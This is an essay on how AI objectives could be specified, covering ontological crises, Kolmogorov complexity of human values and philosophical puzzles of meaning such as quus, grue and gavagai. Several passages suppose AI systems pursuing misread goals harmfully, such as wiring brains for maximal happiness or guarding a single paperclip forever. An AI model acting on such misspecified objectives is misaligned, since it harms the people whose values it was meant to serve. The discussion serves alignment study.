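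Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y should take X's place in the utility function. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake and then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that warmth had never existed, or they could follow this default and value the moving particles as they had valued warmth. Arbital presents this as a choice of values that no physical fact settles, because someone who stops caring about warmth is just as consistent as someone who keeps caring about it.

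The rule also needs one clear Y for each X. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as the same thing, they would learn from physics and chemistry that these are two different things. They could then value both, or decide that they had only ever cared about the fire's heat.

Carbon raises the same question. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12. It forms the same bonds, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but writing that definition required knowing about isotopes. AIXI-atomic's programmers didn't know about neutrons, so they had no reason to say whether an atom with extra neutrons counted as carbon, and their type-6 label is consistent with either answer.

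Most people won't mind how the carbon question is answered, but Arbital compares it with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. For most of history, people dealt with whole human minds and could treat "person" as a single unit. Once they learn that minds have parts, they find that a chimpanzee has some, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. More neuroscience could fill in the details, but it wouldn't settle how much to care about the chimpanzee. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions has to draw the boundary somewhere, and so decides how the chimpanzee should be treated. An automatic procedure for rebinding would do the same, perhaps without anyone noticing.

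### De Blanc's translation between models

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed such a procedure for simple models. An agent has a utility function U defined on the states of an old model, O₀, and comes to believe a new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and applying the old function. In symbols, the new utility function is U ∘ φ.

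To find φ, de Blanc asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. He adds a second map from O₀ back to O₁, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model has a matrix Tˣ for every action x, giving the chance of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A, giving the chance of each sensor reading in each state. He wants

φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x,

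A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

The formulas on the upper line mean that translating a state into the other model, acting there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as acting directly. The formulas below mean that corresponding states should produce the same sensor readings. A computer searches for the two maps that minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when one distribution gives a low probability to something likely under the other.

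De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was

| New cell | Old cell or cells it maps to |
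|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only new cell 5 maps to old cell 4, so U ∘ φ is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The match between the models isn't perfect. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the five cells and moves right. The new model predicts cell 4 with certainty. Translating the agent's starting position into the old model puts it in old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, and moving right takes it to old cell 3 or 4. Translating back gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 on cell 5 and 0.14 on cell 3. This one move contributes −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total mismatch. Some error is unavoidable because the old model has only four states and the new one has five.

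The example is easier than it looks because the agent's sensors detect the right end in both models. If the agent's goal had been old cell 3, one step from the right end, the same map would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.496. That utility for the middle cell may be right, but nobody chose it, since it comes from a search for maps that preserve predictions. The method can't distinguish two states that differ in value but not in anything the models predict.

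de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. The reason is easy to see: a model of just 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states, so each of its transition matrices has about 10⁶⁰ entries. He also leaves open what to do with continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and replacement sensors or motors. The method does nothing for AIXI's programs unless someone first finds the states inside them and gives at least one model a utility function.

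### Learning what a diamond is

Arbital suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses in a language that programmers can read, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. Programmers could search the agent's best network for something that looks like carbon, with each unit bound to four similar units, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly defines utility on a model that the agent learns, to stop it from deluding itself with false inputs, and acknowledges that this requires some assumptions about the environment. Both approaches can pick out the wrong thing, since glass replicas and image-editing software, for example, also cause pictures of diamonds.

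The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would first have to identify them. Arbital points out that an agent that still defines a programmer as something made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields, and so nothing that matches its definition.

In a comment under Arbital's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write it by hand into a model of the world, an approach he thinks is a dead end. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again under new physics, or its beliefs about the word would adjust along with its other beliefs. This is a strong objection to AIXI-atomic as a picture of how anyone would build an AI. But Christiano agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world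 is a real problem. Learning a concept from examples also leaves open what would make the learned concept the right one.

### Values inside a person's own model

People don't directly observe most of what they value. They receive light and sound and infer trees, cars and other people's happiness, which statisticians call latent variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth treats a person as an ideal agent whose utility function takes such variables as its inputs.

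He imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn only that mass graves should stay out of the news. The person cares about whether people are being killed, and the AI needs to serve that rather than the person's estimate of it.

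A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, the variable for their happiness in the person's model of the world refers to nothing, and it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because the person would have to predict what each action leads to. Someone from a premodern society, for example, might have no concept of genetic engineering. Watching what the person does also falls short, because their choices reveal little about how much they value the happiness of people they can never affect.

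If the AI plans with the person's model, it will repeat the person's mistakes about how the world works, but if it uses its own better model, the things the person values may not appear in it. Wentworth's problem is to find what in the world, if anything, each of the person's variables corresponds to, and to say what "corresponds" means. The same problem affects the diamond definition, because counting bonds is itself a translation of what someone wants into physical terms. Some buyers want only mined diamonds, for example, but a laboratory-grown diamond also satisfies Arbital's formula.

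Some philosophers and AI researchers reject the assumption that a utility function must apply to physical states. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against this view, which it calls "reductive utility" and in which each possible world is one physical configuration of the universe. People had values before they knew any of the physics that such a function would need. Without the assumption, we no longer have to define everything in terms of particles, but an AI whose model of the world differs from ours would still have to work out what our words refer to in that model.

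Wentworth thinks one agent's concepts can often be translated into another's model, because a word like "tree" picks out a pattern that would help any observer make predictions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which an agent can guarantee that a variable in its model is translatable into another agent's model, given that both make the same predictions about what they observe. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets these conditions, because each part of the gas is enough to reveal it and, once it is known, one part gives no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell add that some sets of observations have no such variable, even approximately.

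## How long must a specification be, and in what language?

Arbital's definition of diamond takes a few lines, while Yudkowsky concluded in his essay on wishes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. To compare such lengths fairly, we need a measure that doesn't depend on how wordy the author is. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed using the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object. This measure is usually called Kolmogorov complexity.

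### The shortest program

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines someone who wants to send a friend the first ten billion digits of π. The digits look patternless, so a code based on how often each digit occurs needs more than 3 bits per digit, or about 33 billion bits in all. But the sender could transmit the formula

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

and let the friend's computer work out the digits. That message is only a few hundred bits long.

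Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. Choose a reference machine U, meaning a universal computer that reads a program p and may print a result, U(p). The complexity of an object x is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the number of bits in p. It is never much more than the length of x itself, because a program can always quote x in full and print it. (There are two versions of the measure, which differ in whether a program has to mark its own end. The difference is too small to matter here.)

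An objective can be written as a program that calculates the utility of any outcome. Many programs calculate the same utilities, and the length of the shortest one is the objective's complexity. That length depends on the format in which the program receives outcomes. Arbital's definition of diamond is short if outcomes are given as lists of atoms and bonds, and much longer if the program first has to find the atoms.

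No program can calculate K for every string. Bédard proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, we could write a second one that uses it to find and print the first string with a complexity above 2,000 bits. If the instructions for this take 1,000 bits (an invented figure), storing the number 2,000 adds about 23 more. A program of 1,023 bits would then print a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is impossible. If an objective has a working specification of a million bits, its complexity is at most about a million bits, but years of failing to find a shorter specification don't prove that none exists.

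### Changing the machine

The definition mentions a machine, and different machines give different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two suitable reference machines A and B there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter for B that runs on A. Putting that interpreter in front of any program for B gives a program for A with the same output, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting the constant to be hundreds of bits for reasonable machines, not tens of thousands, so a text as long as *War and Peace* would have practically the same complexity on any of them.

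Even if Kolmogorov's optimistic guess is right and changing the machine alters a description's length by only a few hundred bits, that difference could exceed the length of the whole objective. "Maximise paperclips" has 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits per character. The same difference would be negligible for a novel, which runs to millions of bits.

The constant can also be far larger. Take any string s, such as a complete specification of human morality, and build a machine V that follows two rules. If its program is the single bit 1, V prints s. If its program starts with 0, V runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine U. V can do everything U can with programs at most one bit longer, but s has a complexity of only 1 on V. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes machines of this kind. The invariance theorem still holds, because U can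 run V's programs through an interpreter, but that interpreter has to contain s. The constant c is therefore at least K_U(s) − 1, which is nearly the full complexity of the specification on U.

Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) met this problem in *LT^2C^2* when they measured the patterns in short strings of zeros and ones that people had tried to make random. They point out that the constant becomes negligible for very long sequences but is a fundamental problem for short ones. An objective is a single fixed string, so it doesn't help that the constant becomes negligible as strings grow longer.

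Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which we would need in order to reject V as a cheat and use a natural one instead. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. The ranking would have come from a stable set of probabilities, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from a standard machine, but Leike and Hutter observe that someone still has to choose the standard.

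For AIXI, the idealised agent that gives more weight to shorter programs, the choice of language affects behaviour as well as program length. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and build a machine whose language gives a high weight to one peculiar world. That world behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more reward than some small threshold, so it never learns that departing would be safe. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the rigged machine can run the ordinary one using an interpreter only 7 bits long, so it would be difficult to exclude bad machines by interpreter length.

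Comparisons of length can still be useful. Most people would reject V immediately, because its designer plainly built the answer into it. But anyone who claims that an objective is short needs to specify the machine and everything it already contains.

### Background supplied free

Conditional complexity makes part of that dependence explicit. If the machine can also read some other data y at no cost, the complexity of x given y is

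K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }.

Extra data can make x far easier to produce if the data are relevant, and can't make x much harder, because a program can ignore them.

The US government's description of clam-type paperclips is seven pages long, or roughly 170,000 bits at 3,000 characters a page. A supplier who has the government's files needs only the reference "A-A-2792A", which is nine characters or 72 bits. Even without the reference, the supplier could number the files, and picking out one file in a billion takes about 30 bits, plus a short instruction to fetch it.

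The information hasn't disappeared. Bédard proves a chain rule, which states that

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y),

apart from an error that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths. Producing the files and the description together takes at least as much as producing the files. The supplier's order is short because somebody else has already paid for the files.

The question "how long is this objective?" is incomplete without saying what the machine starts with. Two people can give very different lengths and both be right if one assumes a machine that starts with nothing and the other assumes a machine with a physics library or a copy of the internet.

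### Is human value long?

Arbital's *Complexity of value* applies the measure to ethics. Its thesis is that if an AI had to do the right thing without observing people after its makers finished it, its utility function would have to contain a large amount of data, and any simple goal its makers chose would almost certainly be wrong. The thesis covers only goals that someone writes out directly, so an instruction to find out what people want may still be short.

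Arbital supports the thesis with a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life and consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love and friendship, a fair distribution of goods, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital predicts that nobody could encode this list in one page of Python code.

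Freedom often makes people happier, but most people don't value it only for that reason, so the list can't drop freedom and keep only happiness. Arbital argues for this by considering other ways to produce happiness. An AI whose only goal was happiness might well increase people's freedom if it could influence the world only slightly. A powerful one would do better by making a large number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Most people would find that future much worse than one with freedom in it.

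If Arbital is right, most of the list's length must come from the definitions themselves rather than the number of items. *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer* defines a specific machine, based on the language Lisp, on which describing two objects together takes at most 140 bits more than describing them separately. Joining thirty definitions on that machine would add about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which fits easily on a page.

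Arbital illustrates this with programmers trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulated world. The programmers explain that people's relationships should be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is. Each of the programmers' answers adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

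Arbital contrasts this with learning facts, which may have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and people later used the same brains to discover general relativity. If ethics has no such core, an AI that gives good answers to three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth. The contrast is plausible, but the happiness example doesn't establish it. Someone who asked separately about snakes, fruit and planets would also collect a long series of answers that didn't follow from one another, and might never guess that one method could find them all.

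Arbital also describes an exception to the thesis. A very small program might pick out human value by re-running evolution to create a hundred billion intelligent species, then selecting one that resembles humanity. Once the species are numbered, specifying one takes only 37 bits. The program would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy an enormous number of minds, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length. Human value might therefore be simple on the strict definition, so Arbital restricts the thesis to methods that developers could acceptably use.

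### Most strings can't be shortened

Arbital has another argument, which comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If a string can be shortened by at least k bits, some program of at most n − k bits prints it. The number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1,

and each prints at most one string. Dividing by 2ⁿ shows that fewer than 2^(1−k) of all the strings can be shortened by k bits. Of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, for example, at most 255 can be shortened by three.

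Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, and notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of that length can be compressed to 990 bytes. This bound is correct but far too loose. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the fraction is below 2⁻⁷⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²³.

Bédard notes that the bound still holds, by the same proof, when every program can read some fixed data y. If someone fixes a library first and then picks a string at random, the library will almost never help. The government's files help the paperclip supplier only because they already contain the description.

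The bound does not settle the matter, because human values are not a random string. They come from evolution, upbringing and argument, any of which may produce patterns. Ordinary software can shrink the text of a novel to less than half its size, even though nearly every string of a million letters is gibberish that cannot be compressed. The digits of π would look incompressible to anyone who didn't know the formula. Applying the bound to values requires assuming that they contain many independent facts, which is most of what the complexity thesis is meant to establish.

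The counting argument does give a reason not to trust a short rule just because it is elegant. There are very few short rules, so anyone who proposes one needs a reason to think it matches what people value. Arbital mentions Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to improving the compression of sensory information. The failure of such attempts is better evidence against short rules than the counting argument is, although it covers only the rules that someone happened to try.

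### Estimates in bytes

Dearnaley's online essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* puts the length of a specification of human values between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes, which could fit on a memory stick. The range combines rough estimates of several different things.

| Material | Bytes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes of humans and their crops, with basic data on biochemistry and climate | About 10¹⁰ | Unlimited computing power to simulate whole societies |
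| 10,000 textbooks of 1,000 pages, on subjects from medicine to ecology | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | The AI needs the knowledge in a form it can readily use |
| 20 such books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | Treating people as well as zoos treat animals is enough to start with |
| What parents learn about raising children | About 10⁸ | A language model supplies knowledge of people for free |

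The genome estimate is meant as an upper bound, yet the textbooks are up to a hundred times longer. The genome would be useful only to a computer that could simulate generations of people and study what they value. The textbooks are longer because they supply results that people have already worked out, so the computer doesn't need that much computing power.

The lower estimates describe easier tasks. Someone can keep an animal alive and fairly healthy without knowing everything it would want, and parents leave many of their children's later choices to the children. The parenting figure is also a conditional complexity, since the language model already contains a great deal of information about people. A commenter on the essay adds that the specification would be much shorter still given a snapshot of the internet, and that this length is more relevant to an AI that has such data. That seems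 right for anyone planning to build such an AI, but this length doesn't measure how much information human values contain.

These figures are the sizes of materials that might be sufficient, not lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, since a shorter program might specify the same thing. Dearnaley expects that compressing the textbooks would save less than a factor of ten. That may be true of ordinary compression, but it is little evidence about the size of the shortest possible program. Dearnaley also draws a more useful practical conclusion, that 10⁸ bytes is far too much to write without a mistake, but a research project could manage it if small mistakes were tolerable. Whether such mistakes are tolerable is a separate question from length.

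The genome needs a cell to interpret it, just as Lisp needs a Lisp machine. A reader of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, another online essay, objects that an alien who received a piece of human DNA without instructions for interpreting it could not build a human. Dearnaley's list includes the table that matches DNA to amino acids, but a working egg cell contains much more.

People can't yet read the genome fully either. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. There are hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps millions, and biologists still don't know where they all are. This supports the objection less than it may seem to, because enhancers are part of the DNA, and a perfect simulation of the chemistry could find them without a map. The simulation would still need a description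 of the cell and its surroundings.

That description might be short compared with the genome, so adding it might barely change the estimate. The larger omission is everything people learn. Identical twins have nearly the same genome but may want very different lives. Dearnaley explicitly leaves history and social context out of the genome estimate. If a simulation can reveal the values people share by nature, the estimate therefore limits how long a specification of those values must be, but it doesn't cover the values of any particular society.

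### Are paperclips more complex than people?

In the online discussion that produced the wire recipe for a paperclip, one participant claimed that paperclips have a much higher Kolmogorov complexity than human values. The participant assumed a machine that starts with something like the laws of physics, and argued that a general search for goal-seeking processes on it would eventually find humans. Paperclips, the participant said, depend on the same evolutionary history plus a series of cultural accidents.

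The chain rule supports part of the claim that paperclips have "much higher" complexity than people. If the shortest program for paperclips first locates people, it must then specify what distinguishes paperclips from everything else people make. But this adds little to the program's length, because once it has found human civilisation, it can pick out "paperclip" in a dictionary of 500,000 words with a 19-bit number. Under this assumption, paperclips might be slightly more complex than people, but it doesn't follow that they are much more complex.

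The wire recipe, which takes about 330 characters of English, could also be specified without relying on people. A machine programmed with physics but not English could use a list of numbers. The shape has four straight parts and three bends, and two ten-bit numbers would describe each of these seven pieces well enough, for a total of 140 bits. Specifying the wire's thickness, alloy and tolerances might double that. A program to turn the numbers into an arrangement of atoms would add perhaps thousands of bits, but it wouldn't need to contain any history.

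But office workers' concept of a paperclip depends on paper, hands and what people find convenient, rather than on a fixed shape. The shortest specification of that concept may well be one that refers to people. The participant's comparison is therefore more plausible for useful paperclips than for objects of a fixed shape.

Besides finding humans, the program for human values has to extract what they value from what they do and separate it from their mistakes. Nobody has written such a program, so nobody knows how long it would be. If it were very short, human values could be simpler than useful paperclips by a small margin. A machine like V could also reverse the order of any two objectives by giving one of them a one-bit program. The participant was right that the claim is true under some priors, but that is a weak statement because the claim is false under others.

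### Values after reflection

Frankena's list records what people seem to value now. The writer who started another online debate doubted that this tells us how complex their real values are, if those are the values they would endorse after careful reflection. Evolution may have left people with many separate drives, but they could decide on reflection that most of these were only habits of behaviour. The writer gave boredom as an example. People often wish they didn't feel bored, so it isn't obvious that they would choose to keep boredom as a value.

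Other participants replied that brains contain a lot of information, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of it could be reduced to a simple rule. The writer answered that some of this information is clearly irrelevant, such as whatever makes some people curse at random or become addicted to gambling. It takes a further argument to show that much of the rest matters, especially to people who already want their values to be simple.

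This is a good objection to inferring complex values directly from complex motives. But a simple slogan may still need a long specification. One participant pointed out that even utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, leaves many choices open. A programmer would have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether a program becomes happier when it stores a larger number for its pleasure, and whether to maximise total or average well-being. Infinite populations raise further questions, as infinite numbers of paperclips did. Each choice might take only a few bits to record once someone had made it, so the finished theory could still be short. The participant thought finding it might take only a few decades of work.

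Reflection may also lead people to different values. Someone who starts out suspicious of simple theories may protect their love of variety at every step, while someone who likes simple theories may discard it early. In that case, human value has no single complexity, even when measured on one fixed machine. The writer accepted that people could diverge like this and used it to argue that those who favour simple values might end up with them.

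A person who expects the right answer to be simple still has to find out which simple answer it is. Until then, an AI built to their present opinions would need a description of their uncertainty, which could be long. A commenter under Arbital's entry thinks that what we want is plainly not so simple, nor our knowledge of it so secure, that we would irrevocably commit to a particular specification in the near future. The commenter thinks this would be true even if every human were certain of wanting nothing except as much diamond as possible.

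## Can a text explain its own meaning?

A specification has no effect until some machine or person can read it. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a question posted on an online forum, asks where that ability could come from. The example is a superintelligence whose utility is 1 if its owner has coffee and 0 otherwise. The writer asks what the makers would have to do to give a machine this function, even if it is a foolish choice, whereas stories about such machines usually concern the damage they would do to get the coffee.

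### Five ways to ask for coffee

The makers could try to define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms. A bad definition of this kind is easy to write. If it only requires a mixture of atoms that matches coffee to be close to the owner's body, spilling coffee in the owner's lap would satisfy it. The writer sees no way even to begin writing a good one. Researchers don't teach computers to recognise cats by defining "cat" in terms of pixels, and anyone who could write that definition wouldn't need the AI.

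The makers could instead let the machine try things and tell it after each attempt whether they have coffee. The writer sets this aside because the makers would then be supplying the missing definition one verdict at a time instead of specifying a function in advance.

Teaching a machine English and then telling it "bring me coffee" works only if the machine already turns English sentences into objectives and has a motive to pursue them. To create that motive with a written utility function, its makers would need a function that equals 1 when the machine correctly converts people's requests into utility functions and maximises those. Such a function is much harder to write than one about coffee. Teaching the machine a formal language instead doesn't help, since the makers would still have to express "I have coffee" in it.

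A person could surely decide to pursue nothing but coffee, but they would need either a formal definition of what it is to have coffee, which nobody has, or an ordinary sense of it, which nobody has written down. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a single-minded coffee maximiser is possible.

These objections show that none of the five routes produces a self-contained specification, but a specification that relies on something outside itself could still work. If a machine already understands English, "bring me coffee" may state the objective well enough, and getting the machine to pursue it is a separate problem. The writer goes too far in inferring that formal results about utility functions, such as the failure of simple off switches, don't matter in the real world if nobody can install a chosen utility function. The writer grants that any agent whose choices are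 coherent enough acts as if it had some utility function, and a theorem about all utility functions applies to that one too, even if nobody chose it.

### Plus and quus

An obvious remedy is to add the missing explanations to the text, but then someone has to read the explanations. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke turned it into a famous puzzle in 1982. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* presents it, someone who has so far added only small numbers answers "125" to the question "68 + 57 = ?". A sceptic suggests that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

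x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57,

x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions, and by the quus rule the answer should be 5. The sceptic disputes only which function the word "plus" stood for, not the person's arithmetic or memory.

The person might reply that adding means counting. To add 68 and 57, they put 68 marbles in one heap and 57 in another, push the heaps together and count all the marbles. But by "count" they may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. If they give a rule for interpreting "count", the sceptic can reinterpret the words in that rule too.

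Misreading "plus" would greatly change a written objective. Yudkowsky's paperclip formula adds up the seconds each clip lasts. If an agent read its plus signs as quus, one clip lasting a year would score about 31.5 million and two such clips would score 5, so the agent would make a single paperclip and guard it forever.

Kripke's sceptic then argues that nothing else about the person settles what they mean either. One candidate is the person's dispositions, meaning the answers they would give if asked. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers would also fit the person's dispositions. People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who never carries digits and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If people mean whatever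 function their answers fit, 28 is correct, even though we want to call it an error. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word.

That conclusion would apply equally to a customer talking to a waiter and a programmer writing for a machine, so it gives no special reason to worry about machines. The regress of explanations supports a narrower conclusion, that an interpreter must at some point apply a rule without consulting another one. The philosopher John McDowell thinks the paradox arises only because people assume that understanding always requires interpretation. On his view, someone with the right training can add numbers without interpreting a rule. This seems a fair description of people, but the training it relies on is outside the text.

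A formal language has the same gap. Parikh's *Language as Social Software* describes a computer that stores 2 as "aa" and 3 as "aaa", and multiplies them to get "aaaaaa", or 6. If each string instead stands for one less than its number of "a"s, the same run of the same program takes in 1 and 2 and returns 5, so it has computed (1 + 1) × (2 + 1) − 1. The strings are the same under both readings, so the difference matters only to someone who uses them for something, such as ordering cups of coffee.

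### Green and grue

Examples don't settle a text's meaning either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in a simplified version applies to things that are green before a certain time, say the start of 2100, and blue afterwards. Suppose a gardener shows a machine a million green leaves, labels them all "green" and asks it to keep the hedge green. The examples fit "grue" just as well. A machine that took "green" to mean "grue" would keep the hedge green until 2100 and then dye it blue.

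Whether "green" or "grue" is the shorter rule depends on the language, just as the length of a program depends on the reference machine. In English, "green" is shorter because it doesn't mention a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green afterwards) would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", so for that person the definition of "green" mentions the date.

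Goodman's example shows that an interpreter can identify the rule behind a text and its examples only if they already find the same rules simple as the author does. People share this preference for certain rules so fully that they hardly ever notice it. The example doesn't show that "green" has no meaning.

### Rabbits and rearranged words

W. V. O. Quine asked what a translator could learn about an unknown language just by watching its speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The translator points to other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker agrees each time. "Rabbit" fits this evidence, but so do "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear, and "rabbit time-slice", meaning a brief stage in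 a rabbit's life.

Suppose the speaker asks a machine for as many gavagai as possible. If the word means "rabbit", the machine should breed rabbits, but if it means "time-slice of a rabbit", a few very long-lived rabbits might do better. The translator could try to find out which is meant by asking how many gavagai are in the field, but Quine argued that the words for counting can be reinterpreted too. Perhaps the speaker's "how many" means "how many whole animals do the slices belong to". Under either translation, the answers are then the same, and so are the highest-ranked futures. The request becomes dangerous when a machine takes the noun from one translation and the way of counting from the other.

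Hilary Putnam extended the idea to every word at once. *Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) considers a reading of English in which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" to cats, and all the other words change meaning so that the same sentences stay true. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates this with five objects, but three are enough. Suppose a world contains only Ann, her coffee and the café table that the coffee stands on. Ann doesn't own the table, and nothing else has anything or stands on anything.

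| Word | Ordinary reading | Rearranged reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | the coffee |
| "coffee" | the coffee | the table |
| "table" | the table | Ann |
| "has" | has | stands on |

Suppose we rearrange the meanings of some words so that "Ann" refers to the coffee, "coffee" to the table, and "table" to Ann, while "has" means "stands on." "Ann has coffee" is true in the ordinary reading because Ann has the coffee, and in the rearranged reading because the coffee stands on the table. "Ann has a table" is false in both, because Ann doesn't have a table and the coffee doesn't stand on Ann. Every other sentence made from these words is also either true in both readings or false in both, so a complete list of true sentences about this world wouldn't show which reading was right.

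An objective has to rank futures as well as describe the present, and the two readings can give different rankings. A machine could keep "Ann has coffee" true in the rearranged reading by gluing the cup to the table and letting Ann leave without it. But Putnam's argument also allows a more careful rearrangement, in which "has" applies to the coffee and the table in exactly those futures where Ann has the coffee. "Ann has coffee" is then true in the same futures in both readings, so a machine that maximised its truth would behave identically. The permutation argument therefore shows less about objectives than about reference, because a text can settle which outcomes are better without settling what its words refer to. The readings that cause trouble are the ones that fit everything so far and diverge later, as "grue" does.

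Button (2013) stresses in *The Limits of Realism* that Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that words have no fixed reference, and used that absurdity to argue against a form of realism in which words must somehow attach to a world independent of our minds and theories.

### Cases nobody has decided

In most of these examples, a competent speaker knows what the author meant. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, described cases in which nobody does. In *Verifiability* (1945), he imagined an animal that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People have never had to decide whether such an animal is still a cat. Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. We can make "heap" less vague by choosing a number of grains, but we can't write a rule for every possibility, because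 some haven't occurred to anyone.

Open texture is a problem for completeness. A machine that knew everything about how people use the word "coffee" might still have no answer to whether a liquid assembled atom by atom, without any beans, counts as coffee. More background knowledge wouldn't help, because there is no answer until someone decides on one. Such cases are rare in ordinary life, but an optimiser may produce many of them if they are the easiest way to raise its score.

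John Searle considered the opposite case, in which the answer is so obvious that nobody thinks to write it down. In *Literal Meaning* (1978), he argued that even "the cat is on the mat" applies only against background assumptions, such as the presence of gravity. If the cat and the mat are touching as they drift through outer space, it is unclear which is on which. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he described a diner who orders steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver the meal to the diner's house or encase the steak in concrete.

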